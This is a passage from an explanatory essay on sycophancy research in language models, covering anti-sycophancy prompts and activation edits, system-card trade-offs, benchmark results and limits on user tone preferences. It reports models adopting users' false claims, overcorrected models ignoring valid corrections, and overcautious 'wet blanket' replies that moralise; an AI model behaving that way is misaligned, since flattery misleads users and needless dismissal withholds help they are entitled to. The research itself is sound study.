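Overcorrecting for sycophancy can make models stubborn as well as cold. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by using system prompts to tell models not to defer to the user. For open models, they also adjusted internal activations. Both methods made models less likely to accept a claim from an expert, a textbook or a tool, including when the claim corrected a mistake. The drop in deference to users was correlated with the drop in deference to reliable sources, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones.

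Sycophancy and responsiveness to valid corrections seem to rely on some of the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, standard benchmark scores barely changed, but the models became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer also hardly changed how often they followed a user's false claim. At least on factual questions, then, a remedy aimed only at approval-seeking may miss part of the cause.

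*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which a direction associated with sycophancy inside a model also suppressed agreement with users who were right. The paper's own results suggest that a bare challenge can help a model find its mistakes if the model can reason before replying. A test that counts only how often a model abandons right answers would miss that benefit.

More reassuringly, none of the eight models in FIGS broke the rule about changing position in response to good evidence, even with the accuracy prompt. This may be because the evidence in FIGS was stronger. A user there might share a message in which a colleague admits sabotage, whereas Shapira and colleagues' models mostly received an assertion and a description of its source. Models may handle strong evidence well but give too little weight to an unsupported claim from a reliable source.

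Anthropic also reported a trade-off in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. It said sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much, had become slightly more common. Yet Sonnet 5 adopted users' contradicting claims 78% of the time in Shapira and colleagues' test, so improvement on a company's own measure of sycophancy doesn't guarantee resistance to every kind.

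OpenAI similarly reported "significant advances" in "minimizing sycophancy" in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. Some users found that model so cold that they campaigned for GPT-4o's return. In FIGS, the newer GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the sycophancy scenarios with an ordinary prompt, although the scenarios were designed to be difficult.

### How far users can choose

A reasonable objection to reducing the tilt is that adults are entitled to the manner they prefer. Wanting a gentle assistant, or one that skips the counterarguments when helping with a campaign speech, is not a mistake that developers need to train away. Raters' preferences about tone are legitimate evidence of what helps them.

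That entitlement covers how an assistant delivers a correction, and even how often it repeats one. It doesn't extend to preferences that would leave the user with a false belief or hide something they need to know to make a decision. A user who has already heard that antibiotics don't cure colds can tell the assistant to drop the subject, but someone who has never heard it can't make an informed choice to go without the correction. The entitlement is weaker still when someone else is harmed, such as a sister whom the user cuts off with the assistant's approval.

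Training that changes a model's manner can also change the substance of its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% with users who seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% with those who invited it.

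Stored profiles make this harder to control because they can contain both a user's preferred tone and beliefs that an answer may need to correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest limiting, rewriting or leaving out the profile when a question calls for factual correction. An assistant answering a question about a cold could then keep the note that the user likes gentle wording but leave out their belief that antibiotics treat colds.
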